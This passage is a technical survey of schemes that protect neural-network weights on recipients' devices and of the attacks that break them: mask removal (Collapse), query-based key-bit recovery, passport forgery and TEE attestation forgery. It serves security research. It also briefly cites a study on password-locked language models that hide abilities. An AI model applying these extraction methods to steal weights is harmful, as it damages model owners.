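The size of the tables is a bigger problem for the owner. Suppose every 8-bit weight had its own scrambled multiplication table, with 256 entries of 16 bits, and its own tables for adding the product to a 32-bit total four bits at a time. Each weight would then take about 3 kilobytes, so a 7-gigabyte model would grow to more than 20 terabytes. This is hundreds of millions of times smaller than the estimate for the 2014 obfuscator, but still impractical for most recipients. The design would also inherit the weaknesses of white-box AES.

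The owner would also lose one of that design's main defences, the scrambling of the program's overall input and output, because a recipient has to type ordinary prompts and read ordinary answers. According to Muir, removing this scrambling from the AES design reduces the search for the key from 2^128 possibilities to 2^32.

Cryptographers design AES to withstand unlimited queries, so perfect obfuscation would keep the key safe. Ordinary models lack this protection, and a recipient could still copy or distil a perfectly obfuscated model.

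## Transformations that disguise weights and architecture

Developers can also disguise a model with methods that add much less overhead than white-box tables. They can scramble the model file and its code, add useless parts to the network, or alter the weight matrices and undo the change during the computation. Researchers have found attacks on all of these methods, often because a disguise has to follow a pattern to keep the model fast and its answers correct.

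### Renamed layers and hardened code

In a TensorFlow Lite file, a convolution layer, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, is labelled Conv2D. *ModelObfuscator* replaces the label with a random string such as Tozwyu, copies the library's convolution code under the new name, and recompiles the library so the app still runs. It also hides the parameters, because their number and shape would reveal the type of layer, and adds fake layers and shortcuts between layers. In tests on ten models, these changes stopped existing tools from parsing and converting the model files. They added 20 per cent to storage and almost nothing to running time.

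Those tests show that automatic tools can't read the file, but a person may still be able to read the code, because the function called Tozwyu still performs a convolution. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that *ModelObfuscator* fails against code analysis.

An owner can instead compile the whole model into machine code, which contains no layer names. Zhong, Wu and colleagues, in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, extended an earlier attack on such programs. The attacker runs each function on random numbers, records every instruction, and traces the first output number back to the inputs and weights that produced it. The result might be

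out0 = in0·w0 + in1·w1 + in3·w2 + in4·w3.

In a 3-by-3 image numbered row by row from 0, inputs 0, 1, 3 and 4 form the top left square, so the function is a convolution with a 2-by-2 grid of weights. The attack works because compilers usually give each main operation its own function and nearly all the code runs on every input.

General-purpose code obfuscators can greatly slow this attack but rarely stop it. Zhong and colleagues tried four of them on six models and still recovered the type and dimensions of 98.5 per cent of the operations. One of the four, Tigress, made the models 194 to 633 times slower.

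They then built NeuroShield, an obfuscator for neural networks. It merges several operations into one function and reorders loops so that the program doesn't finish any single output early. It also adds fake operations that replace the real ones when a chosen neuron's value falls outside the range it had on the training data. Random test inputs tend to trigger the fake operations, so the attacker records the wrong ones. Against NeuroShield, the attack recovered only 1 of 33 functions in the vision models and 201 of 426 in the language models. The protected models ran 8 to 36 per cent slower.

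NeuroShield is less convincing against a legitimate recipient. Someone who has received an image classifier can give it ordinary photographs, which normally lead to the real operations, although Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know what valid inputs look like. The model's protection then depends mainly on the merging. With merging alone, the same attack recovered 12 per cent of the vision functions and 62 per cent of the language functions, even though it is designed for functions with only one main operation.

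The program also no longer matches the original exactly, because an unusual but valid input can trigger a fake operation. A protein model's accuracy on test data fell from 89.3 to 86.0 per cent, although the other five models lost less than half a percentage point.

None of these figures measures whether an attacker can recover the weights. The compiler stores all the weights in one continuous block of memory. NeuroShield leaves them there and hides only which operation uses which part of the block.

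### Neurons that cancel out

Adding neurons that have no effect on the output changes a network's structure without changing what it computes. Yan and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as a way for a thief to defeat watermarks, identifying marks that an owner reads from particular positions in the weights. An owner could use the same method to hide a network's real structure.

Take the earlier network with two hidden neurons and the output f = 3·h1 − 2·h2 + 4. Someone could publish this instead:

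f = h1 + 2·h1′ − 2·h2 + 5·u − 5·u′ + 0·v + 4

Here h1′ is a copy of h1, u′ is a copy of a new neuron u, and v is any neuron. The network now has six hidden neurons and gives the same output as before on every input. Shuffling and rescaling the neurons would make the additions harder to spot by eye.

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents CANON, a program that removes such neurons automatically. It runs the network on sample inputs and groups the neurons that switch on and off together. If the values within a group are also proportional, it adds their output weights, adjusted for scale. In the example, h1 and h1′ have weights of 1 and 2, so CANON merges them into one neuron with a weight of 3. The weights of u and u′ add to zero, so it deletes both, and it deletes v because v's weight is already zero. In a network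 with branches, CANON makes matching changes wherever a later layer uses the affected outputs.

Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on four image networks with nine watermarking schemes, after adding dummy neurons equal in number to a fifth of each layer's neurons. In every run, the recovered watermarked weights matched the originals up to order and scale, with no loss of accuracy. Most recoveries took less than a minute.

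All the tests used handwritten digits. More importantly, CANON doesn't carry its changes through attention or layer normalisation, which language models use throughout, so the results don't show that it could clean up a whole language model. But language models also contain pairs of ordinary layers with the same form as the example, and the same test should apply to dummy neurons there.

Zhang and colleagues try to prevent this kind of recovery with VeilNN, which also changes the real weights. VeilNN is designed to protect other phones when an attacker extracts the model from one. The attacker can use that model to compute adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause errors, which also work on every other phone with the same model. VeilNN therefore gives each phone a different version by adding groups of neurons that cancel out, splitting and merging layers, and slightly perturbing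 the weights. At the recommended settings, about 49 per cent of the attacks failed on other devices, and accuracy differed from the original model's by about 3 per cent on average.

Zhang and colleagues call the disguise irreversible, partly because an attacker would have to consider 2^n possible groups of added neurons in a layer of n. The number of groups protects the model only if the attacker has to search through them, as with the number of scramblings in white-box AES. CANON instead finds groups by comparing activations, though Jiang and colleagues tested it on neurons that cancel exactly, not on perturbed ones. A thief may not need to reverse the disguise, because the perturbed model is nearly as accurate as the original.

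### Sharing the work with an untrusted GPU

The most thoroughly studied disguises rely on secure hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Many devices have one, but it is usually too small and slow to run a language model alone. Most of the model's arithmetic is multiplying a matrix of inputs, X, by a matrix of weights, W. A GPU does this quickly, but the device's owner can read everything on it, so the TEE gives the GPU a disguised matrix W′. The GPU returns X·W′, and the TEE converts this to X·W. The TEE also carries out lighter steps, such as normalisation.

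A completely random mask R would hide W perfectly. If the weights are integers modulo q, and each entry of R is equally likely to be any such integer, then W + R is uniformly random whatever W is. But the GPU returns X·(W + R), and the TEE has to subtract X·R to recover X·W. R is as large as W and has no pattern that would speed up the multiplication, so the TEE does as much work computing X·R as it would computing X·W itself.

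Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, describe four operations that are cheaper to undo:

| Operation | Disguised matrix | How the TEE recovers X·W |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask S, with few non-zero entries | W + S | Subtracts X·S |
| Low-rank mask L, whose columns all combine a few fixed columns | W + L | Subtracts X·L |
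| Column scaling D | W·D | Divides each column by its factor |
| Column permutation P | W·P | Puts the columns back in order |

The number of fixed columns is the rank of L. A mask of rank 2 can be written as A·Bᵀ, where A and B have two columns each, so the TEE multiplies X by A and then multiplies the result by Bᵀ. When X and W are 768-by-768 matrices, this takes about 2.4 million multiplications, compared with 453 million for X·W.

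### One formula for seven schemes

Zhou and colleagues show that seven schemes published since 2021 disguise their matrices with nothing but these operations. The schemes are NNSplitter, Magnitude, LoRO, SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak, and all of them are instances of

W′ = (W + S + L)·D·P.

| Scheme | What it does to the weights | Operations used |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Changes about 0.002 per cent of them | S |
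| Magnitude | Changes about 1 per cent of them | S |
| LoRO | Adds the product of two thin matrices | L |
| SOTER | Multiplies them by secret factors | D |
| TSQP | Hides the scale needed to interpret them | D |
| TransLinkGuard | Shuffles them differently in each layer | P |
| ArrowCloak | Scales columns, adds multiples of a secret column v, then shuffles | L, D, P |

Some schemes work on rows instead of columns, but turning the matrix on its side makes the two cases equivalent.

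ArrowCloak computes (W·D1 + v·c)·P, where D1 scales the columns and c is a row of secret multipliers. Factoring out D1 puts this in the form (W + L)·D1·P, where L = v·c·D1⁻¹. Every column of L is a multiple of v, so L is a low-rank mask of rank 1.

Applying the operations more often or in a different order still produces a transformation that fits the formula. Shuffling columns and then scaling them is the same as scaling them first, with the factors rearranged, and then shuffling. Scaling or shuffling keeps a sparse mask sparse and doesn't raise the rank of a low-rank mask. The sum of two sparse masks has at most their combined number of non-zero entries, and the sum of two low-rank masks has at most their combined rank. Any computationally practical combination therefore reduces to one sparse mask S, one low-rank mask L, one scaling D and one permutation P.

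### What scaling and shuffling leave visible

Owners often start from a public base model and train it further on private data, which usually changes the weights only a little. For example, in a matrix with two rows and three columns, the owner scales each private column and sends the columns to the GPU in a different order.

| Public column | Private column | Factor | Column on the GPU | Position on the GPU |
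|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 10) | (41, 11) | 2 | (82, 22) | Second |
| (10, 30) | (9, 31) | 3 | (27, 93) | Third |
| (−20, 30) | (−21, 29) | 0.5 | (−10.5, 14.5) | First |

The attacker doesn't know the private columns, the factors or the positions, but can divide the second number in each column by the first. The public columns give 0.25, 3 and −1.5. The columns on the GPU, in the order they appear, give −1.38, 0.27 and 3.44. The attacker can recover the original order by matching the closest ratios, because scaling a column doesn't change its ratio.

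The attacker then estimates the factors by comparing lengths. The public column (−20, 30) has length 36.1 and its match on the GPU has length 17.9, so the attacker multiplies the match by about 2.01 and gets (−21.1, 29.2). This is much closer to the private column than to the public one, so the attacker has recovered most of what the private training changed. Real columns contain hundreds of numbers, and unrelated directions in so many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so the right match stands out even more.

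An earlier attack called ArrowMatch uses this weakness against schemes that scale and permute. LoRO's designers also used closeness to a public model to attack schemes based on permutation, scaling and sparse masks. A 2024 attack by Ziqi Zhang and others targeted additive masks. Each attack was aimed at particular kinds of disguise, and designers responded with new combinations, such as ArrowCloak, which adds a low-rank mask that changes the directions of the columns.

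### The Collapse attack

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, works on the whole formula. The attacker owns the device and can record everything that passes between the TEE and the GPU, but doesn't break into the TEE. They also need three other things:

- several differently masked copies of each matrix, which they can collect because many schemes change the mask every few rounds;
- the public base model, which they can identify with known fingerprinting techniques;
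- labelled examples of the model's task, amounting to no more than 1 per cent of the original training data, which they can collect by querying the model.

In the main version of the attack, S stays the same while L, D and P change from copy to copy. The attack then has three stages.

**Aligning the columns.** The attacker takes k columns from one masked copy and k from another, and computes the rank of all 2k columns together. If both sets come from the same k original columns, the rank is k + 2r, because the original columns contribute k and the two masks, each of rank r, contribute r each. Every original column that appears only in the second set adds 1 to the rank. With k = 32 and r = 2, a perfect match gives 36, one wrong column gives 37, and two sets with little in common reach the maximum of 64. The attacker swaps columns until the rank falls to 36, then removes one column from each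 set at a time to find which ones match. The attacker can then extend the match to the whole matrix by adding more columns in pairs.

**Removing the low-rank mask.** The attacker now has four masked copies with their columns in the same order. They use the first two copies to find the directions that two separate blocks of columns share. The original columns in the blocks are different, so the only shared directions come from the masks. The other two copies give a second set of mask directions. For each column, the attacker then solves for the mask components and relative scale that make the copies agree. With r = 2 and 768 numbers per column, this gives 768 linear equations in 9 unknowns. Subtracting the mask leaves the columns of (W + S)·D, still in an unknown order.

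**Matching the public model.** The attacker estimates the order and scale of the columns by comparing their directions and lengths with those in the base model, as in the small example. The entries that differ most from the base model are probably the ones that S changed, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Training on the small set of labelled examples corrects much of the remaining error.

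Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the mask more often can weaken a scheme, because the changes supply the extra copies that the first two stages of the attack need. Frequent changes are meant to stop an attacker from accumulating information about the mask. Keeping one mask permanently doesn't protect schemes without L, because an attacker can apply the last stage directly to their masked matrices. Zhou and colleagues also outline a version of the attack for schemes that change S each time.

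### How good the stolen models were

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 models, which have between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters. They used ten combinations of model and task, covering text and image classification. The table gives the average accuracy after training from different starting points on the small set of examples.

| Starting point | Average accuracy |
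|---|---|
| Disguised weights, used as they are | 40 to 41 per cent |
| Public base model | 62.5 per cent |
| Weights recovered from five of the published schemes | 90.3 to 90.6 per cent |
| Weights recovered from the full formula | 90.0 per cent |
| The private weights themselves | 91.1 per cent |

The black-box baseline is the public base model, since anyone who can query the model could start from there. Collapse averaged 1.45 times that baseline, compared with 1.46 times for someone who had the private weights, so the disguises added almost no protection.

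The first row helps explain why the schemes had looked secure. Disguised weights are a worse starting point than the public model, so an attacker gains nothing by simply training from them. According to Zhou and colleagues, designers typically showed that a few obvious attacks failed and concluded that their scheme was safe.

The accuracy figures come from one run per combination, and classification is a narrower test than generating text. But the result doesn't depend only on the final training, since in three further runs on BERT-Base, the attack put all the columns in the right order and its estimate of the low-rank mask was 99.97 per cent similar to the real one.

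Owners who train a model from scratch and never publish a related one are better protected, because the attack's last stage needs a base model. The first two stages don't, so they would still remove the low-rank mask, leaving only the order and scale of the columns to protect the model.

### A repair that nobody has properly attacked

Collapse depends on each masked column containing only one original column, so Zhou and colleagues propose mixing columns in pairs. For columns a and b, the TEE might give the GPU a + 3b and 2a + 7b. The TEE can undo this with little computation, since 7·(a + 3b) − 3·(2a + 7b) = a and (2a + 7b) − 2·(a + 3b) = b. Zhou and colleagues also mix the matrix's rows, change the inputs to match, and keep the sparse and low-rank masks.

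With this repair, the average accuracy of the stolen models fell to 62.2 per cent, about the same as the black-box baseline. But Zhou and colleagues ran Collapse unchanged. They explicitly do not claim that the repair is secure, and they leave attacks designed for it to future work.

Mixing columns in pairs would be weak on its own. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 possible pairs, so an attacker could test which pair of public columns best fits each column stored on the GPU. Mixing the rows as well blocks this simple search, but it doesn't rule out a better one. An older scheme, GroupCover, mixes larger groups of columns. Zhou and colleagues point out that it groups them by similarity, which a public base model may help an attacker guess.

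The repair adds little overhead, but the overhead is already high. In a Python prototype, one block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds with the repair and 923 with ArrowCloak. The GPU accounted for only about 5 or 6 milliseconds in each case, and moving data and removing masks took most of the rest. GPUs with their own TEE can avoid masks, but many devices don't have one.

### Whether a cheap mask can be secure

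The TEE saves work only if it can compute X·R much faster than X·W, so R must have a structure that speeds up the multiplication. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but a rank-2 mask of that size depends on only about 3,000 numbers. Someone who knows roughly what W looks like therefore has far more equations than unknowns.

That doesn't always make the equations easy to solve. In the mask S + L, each row is a combination of a few fixed rows, with errors in some positions. Data in the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem have the same form, and the hardness of LPN is one of the assumptions behind Jain, Lin and Sahai's obfuscator. Suppose all the numbers are modulo a large prime, and the TEE chooses L and the errors at random and replaces both whenever it changes the mask. If LPN is hard at the chosen size, S + L looks completely random to an efficient attacker, so W + S + L hides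 W. This would be a proof based on a well-studied problem, which is much stronger evidence than the failure of a few known attacks.

However, the mask has to be much larger. The simplest attack on LPN picks as many positions as the rank of L and solves for the secret coefficients, which works only if none of those positions contains an error. With a rank of 128 and errors in half the positions, each attempt has about a 1 in 2^128 chance of succeeding. For a 768-by-768 matrix, removing L would then take a third of the original multiplications and removing S another half, so the TEE would save only a sixth of its work.

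Larger matrices make this more attractive. At a width of 8,192, a rank of 546 with errors in 15 per cent of positions gives the same protection against that attack, and the TEE would do about 28 per cent of the original work. If attacks on LPN improved, the masks would have to be larger. The GPU would also have to calculate exactly modulo a prime, instead of using the approximate arithmetic it is built for.

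Even a secure mask on W would not protect the weights if the GPU received the inputs in plain form. Suppose two layers have a ReLU between them, and the attacker records the inputs to both. Every positive input to the second layer is an exact output of the first, which gives the attacker a linear equation in one neuron's weights and bias. For a neuron with 768 inputs, 769 independent equations are enough to find all 769 values. The TEE would therefore have to disguise the inputs as well as the weights, and undo both disguises with little computation.

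## Neural networks locked with a key

Unlike a disguised model, which gives good answers to anyone who has the file, a locked model also requires a secret key, usually a string of bits. The owner can therefore publish the file and sell the key. A thief who has the file but no key might attack the lock, as might a paying recipient who has both and may want a copy that runs without the key. Most designers have concentrated on the thief.

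If the key or the unlocked weights pass through memory that the recipient controls, the recipient can simply read them there. How well a lock protects against recipients therefore depends on where the key is held while the model runs.

### Flipping the signs of neurons

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) proposes a lock called the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). The owner picks some hidden neurons and gives each one a key bit K. If z is the neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, the neuron outputs ReLU(z) when K = 0 and ReLU(−z) when K = 1. The owner chooses the key before training and trains the network with these sign flips in place, so the weights fit that key.

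Suppose an owner publishes this network with three hidden neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2 − 3

z2 = x2 − x3 + 1

z3 = x3 − 2

f = 2·h1 + 3·h2 − 4·h3

The key is 101, so h1 = ReLU(−z1), h2 = ReLU(z2) and h3 = ReLU(−z3). The network answers "yes" when f is positive. Without the key, ordinary software flips nothing:

| Input | f with the key | f without the key |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | −2, "no" | 6, "yes" |
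| (0, 0, 2) | 6, "yes" | 0, "no" |
| (5, 2, 3) | 0, "no" | 4, "yes" |

In tests on several networks and image collections, Chakraborty and colleagues found that unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73 to 80 per cent.

The key is stored on a chip. According to *Older and Wiser* (2024), the design modifies the circuits that multiply and add in an accelerator similar to Google's TPU. The recipient owns the chip but can't read the key from it. In a software version, the key would be in ordinary memory, and a recipient could use it to save an unlocked network. They would only have to change the first neuron's sum to −x1 − x2 + 3, do the same for the third, and discard the key.

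### Recovering the key one bit at a time

The chip hides the key but still responds to queries. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker with the published weights and a licensed device that returns scores can recover the key from those responses.

The attack resembles the sign test used to extract weights from queries, but it is much easier because the attacker already knows the weights and can calculate where each neuron switches. To test the second neuron, the attacker starts at (1, 0, 1), where z2 = 0. Raising x2 by 1 and lowering x1 by 1 increases z2 while leaving z1 and z3 unchanged. If the output changes, the neuron is active when z2 is positive, so its key bit is 0. If the output changes only when the step is reversed, the key bit is 1.

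| Neuron | Starting input | f at the start | f when z rises by 1 | f when z falls by 1 | Key bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

In a deeper network, the attacker finishes one layer before starting the next. Some layers have more neurons than an earlier layer, so no change to the input can change just one neuron's sum. For those neurons, Li and colleagues replace each unknown flip with an adjustable number between −1 and 1, then train only these numbers until the network's outputs match the device's. To check the result, they calculate where the next layer's neurons should switch and test whether the device's output bends there. If it doesn't, they try changing the bits they are least sure of.

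They recovered every key bit in all their tests. The table shows the longest key they tried on each network:

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the key | Average accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
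| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1.9 hours |

For the two-layer network, the attacker needed three more queries for each additional key bit, although each bit doubled the number of possible keys. The number of queries rose faster for ResNet-18, but it stayed far below the number needed to try every key.

The wrong-key results for the two larger networks are just as damaging, because a thief who guessed the key at random would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Li and colleagues flipped at most 196 neurons, a small share of those in ResNet-18, which may explain why they did not see the collapse that Chakraborty and colleagues reported. Locking more neurons would probably reduce a thief's accuracy further.

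The attack relies on ReLU, so Li and colleagues used a ReLU version of the transformer. It also needs scores, not just labels. The researchers argue that it extends to locks that alter single weights or use an operation other than a sign flip, but they tested only sign flips.

### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, use a set of secret numbers called a passport. A passport layer follows a convolution and multiplies each channel of its output by a scale factor γ, then adds a bias β. The network doesn't store γ and β. It calculates them by applying the convolution's own weights W to the passport and averaging the results:

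γ = Avg(W ∗ Pγ) and β = Avg(W ∗ Pβ),

where ∗ is convolution and Pγ and Pβ are the two parts of the passport.

With a single neuron, the convolution reduces to a weighted sum. Let W = (2, −1), Pγ = (3, 4) and Pβ = (1, 1). Then γ = 2·3 − 4 = 2 and β = 2·1 − 1 = 1. The input (5, 3) has a weighted sum of 7, so the layer outputs 2·7 + 1 = 15. If someone submits (1, 4) for Pγ, γ becomes −2 and the output is −13, which a following ReLU turns into 0. But submitting (1, 0) gives γ = 2, so the output is again 15. Any passport that produces the correct γ and β will work, and many do.

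Fan and colleagues describe three ways to use passports, and only one of them locks the network. In that version, the recipient gets the passport with the model and supplies it on every run, which makes the model about 10 per cent slower. With the passport, the recipient could calculate each γ and β once, store them, and pass on an ordinary network that needs no passport. In the other two versions, the owner keeps the passport as proof of ownership and distributes a network that runs without it.

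The lock at first looked strong against a thief. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, random passports gave 10 per cent accuracy, the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues then considered a thief who had all the original training data, froze the weights and searched for γ and β. This thief reached at most 84 per cent on AlexNet and 70 per cent on ResNet-18, compared with 91 and 95 per cent with the real passport. The researchers attributed the gap to the signs of the scale factors. γ rarely changes sign because, as it approaches zero, the channel's output almost disappears and training stalls.

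Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, removed that obstacle. A thief can easily find the passport layers because their scale factors and biases are missing. The attack puts ordinary scale factors there and passes them through a small trainable network, which lets the factors cross zero more easily. One version handles each factor separately with ten hidden neurons, and the other handles a layer's factors together. The published weights stay fixed. The added network always receives the same numbers, so after training the thief can save its outputs as ordinary scale factors and delete the network.

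Using less than 10 per cent of the training data (fewer than 5,000 labelled pictures for CIFAR-10), the attack reached accuracy within 2 per cent of what the real passport gives. It also worked with pictures from the same source that weren't in the owner's training set. In a separate test with the full training data and one passport layer, Chen and colleagues found working scale factors that shared only about 60 per cent of their signs with the originals. Fan and colleagues had shown only that one way of training the factors didn't work when they concluded from failed searches that forgery was impossible.

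### Weights that unlock when the program runs

An owner can instead encrypt the weights after training, without changing the training itself. Lederer and colleagues describe a scheme by Alam and colleagues that derives a separate key for each weight from a master key, then disguises the weight with a substitution table. For each query, the user's program derives the same keys and reverses the substitution. Lin and colleagues rearrange the weights of a few layers, which leaves their overall distribution unchanged and makes the lock harder to notice.

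SCCH (2024), an Austrian software research centre, ties the key to a particular machine. Small manufacturing differences give each circuit physical properties that are hard to copy, which software can use as a fingerprint. The owner encrypts the most important parts of the model with the fingerprint of the customer's machine, and that machine decrypts them whenever the model runs. A cloned machine has the wrong fingerprint, so the model gives worse results.

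Such a lock can stop someone who copies the file to another machine. It offers much less protection against the customer, who can copy the decrypted weights from ordinary memory, as researchers did with encrypted models in mobile apps. Lin and colleagues propose decrypting each layer on the chip to prevent this, which makes the lock depend on hardware again.

### Authorisation schemes from 2025 and 2026

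*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) places a digital-signature check beside the classifier. Authorised users sign their requests with a signing key. The program returns the classifier's prediction if the signature is valid and something else if it isn't. The program contains only the public verification key, so reading it doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

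But they claim security for this protocol only against people limited to querying the model. Someone who has the program can delete the check and read the classifier's predictions directly. The provably hidden password checks described earlier have the same weakness when they only return yes or no.

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a scheme that makes the calculation itself depend on the user's key. KeyObf multiplies the weights in one layer by a factor α and corrects for this at a later layer by multiplying by 1/α. It splits the correction into two factors, one stored in the model file and one that the key unlocks. If α is 0.2, for example, the correction is 5, which the owner could split into 2 in the file and 2.5 behind the key. Someone who deletes the authentication step still lacks the second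 factor, so the values are 2.5 times too small.

Song and colleagues therefore tested searches for the missing factors instead of assuming that the authentication code is impossible to bypass, but they do assume that authorised users won't share their keys. The program recovers the hidden factors on the user's machine, where the user could read them. Each user has a separate key and credential, but the hidden factors must be the same for everyone, because the owner can add users without changing the model. If one user published the factors, every copy would be unlocked.

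### Why unlocking costs less than training

Most of these locks withhold a small part of what training produced. In Fan and colleagues' AlexNet, three passport layers have 896 channels in total, each with one scale factor and one bias. The thief lacks these 1,792 numbers but has about 2.5 million trained weights, including the filters that detect edges and shapes. Someone training from scratch has to learn all of these values, and so needs much more data than the thief.

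A partly correct key is also useful to an attacker. When Fan and colleagues changed about a tenth of the scale-factor signs, accuracy on a 100-category task fell by only about 5 per cent, so the attacker can improve a guess gradually.

Locks on language models have a similar weakness. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore abilities that a model had learned to show only when given a password.

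One defence against fine-tuning is to make the locked network a poor starting point for further training. Chakraborty and colleagues trained networks with the key in place for this purpose, and reported that their scheme, HPNN, resisted fine-tuning. Li and colleagues reported that fine-tuning from a random wrong key took more computation than training a new network. The defence does not prevent an attacker from recovering the key, which requires no retraining. In addition, ResNet-18 with a wrong key hardly needed fine-tuning.

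Another defense is to make the network fragile, so that even slight fine-tuning ruins its predictions. Lederer and colleagues describe a method by Szentannai and colleagues that does this by splitting neurons into several parts whose effects add up to the original. The method also adds useless neurons as decoys. The added neurons resemble the padding that CANON removes, so an attacker might be able to restore the original neurons before fine-tuning.

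Encrypting every weight with a sound cipher would leave a thief with no usable weights to fine-tune, but the recipient's machine would still have to decrypt them. Lederer and colleagues surveyed 11 schemes for controlling access to models and reported robustness tests for only five. Most of the designers also didn't explain how an owner would manage or revoke keys.

Several newer designs rely more on hardware. *Older and Wiser* uses transistor ageing to make authorised chips operate differently from others. Clifford (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, reports that locking a model to particular hardware adds negligible overhead and makes the model much less usable elsewhere. *A novel obfuscation method based on majority logic for preventing unauthorized access* (2025) combines a key with purpose-built hardware for binary networks. For future research, Li and colleagues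 suggest building key bits into the accelerator's arithmetic units, so that each bit affects many neurons and is harder for an attacker to isolate.

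## Other ways to deliver a capable model without usable weights

No software-only method described so far both protects a large model's weights from the recipient and runs at a practical speed. An owner who wants to deliver a model today therefore has to keep part of the system, such as a processor, a small chip or a few layers on a server, out of the recipient's reach.

### The whole model in secure hardware

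The masking schemes described earlier give disguised matrices to a GPU that the recipient can read. Newer NVIDIA GPUs can act as trusted execution environments (TEEs) themselves, so the whole model can run in secure hardware on the customer's premises. NVIDIA publishes a design for this:

1. The owner sends the customer the weights in encrypted form.
2. When the customer's machine starts, it produces an attestation, which is signed evidence of the hardware and software it is running.
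3. A key-release service checks the evidence and sends the decryption key only if the configuration is an approved one.
4. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model there.

The customer's prompts and answers stay on site, and the owner sees neither.

Google was an early supplier of frontier models in this form. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in August that customers could run Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro with confidential computing on both CPUs and GPUs through Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's software in the customer's data centre. SC Media names GovTech Singapore and Japan's KDDI among the first users. In March, Fortanix (2026) announced a product that lets other model developers distribute their models to customers' sites in a similar way.

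Hardware protection slows a model only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests of a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Turning protection on reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, with an average of 3.9 per cent over 14 settings. These are the vendor's own figures, and its table omits the delay before the first token, although NVIDIA lists that delay among its measurements. Even a much larger slowdown would be trivial compared with the overhead of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

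### Forging the evidence

The owner has to trust that nobody can forge an attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) showed that someone with physical access to the server can forge one with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker places a small circuit board between a memory module and the motherboard to record all the data passing between them (The Hacker News, 2025).

The processor encrypts the recorded data deterministically, so the same data at the same address always give the same ciphertext. When the processor signs an attestation, it looks up entries in a table, using a few bits of a secret number each time. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry as the processor fills the table, then recognises the entries as the processor reads them back. With a table of 16 entries, each lookup would reveal four bits, so 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number. The attacker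 can then calculate the signing key from the secret number.

Chuang and colleagues signed false attestations with an Intel key from a fully updated machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running a language-model application without TEE protection. They did not attack a Gemini installation, but a key-release service that accepted such evidence would send the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine, where the recipient could copy the weights.

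Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. A recipient who administers the machine can do this easily. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD consider attacks that require physical access outside the scope of their products' protection. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel has said an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors.

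The proposed remedies are to check that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or to accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. These suit an owner whose customer is a bank with guarded premises and a reputation to lose, because the owner mainly needs protection from dishonest employees and outside hackers. They don't help when the customer itself might steal the model.

The GPU's own protections are also hard to assess from outside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, found that closed components still hinder analysis. It also found that the system encrypts bulk data but exposes some information about message queues.

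### A program that needs a small chip

A general-purpose TEE is complicated, which gives attackers many places to look for flaws. *OBSCURE*, by Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues, uses a much simpler secure element, a separate chip that performs a few instructions at a time on encrypted values. The rest of the program runs on the recipient's ordinary machine.

Suppose the program computes 3·x + 2, and the owner wants to hide the 3 and the 2. The recipient submits x = 5 to the chip and gets back an encryption of 5. They return it with an encrypted instruction that means "multiply by 3", and get an encryption of 15. Another encrypted instruction adds 2, and the chip releases the answer, 17.

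The recipient might try to skip the multiplication and apply the last instruction to the encrypted 5, which would give 7 and reveal the 2. To prevent this, the chip checks that each ciphertext came from the right earlier step. It also ties every ciphertext to one run, so the recipient can't combine values from different inputs.

If nobody can tamper with the chip or read its keys, and the encryption and hash function are secure, the scheme achieves virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation for every program it supports. As with the oracle in ideal obfuscation, the impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the recipient never gets the part inside the chip.

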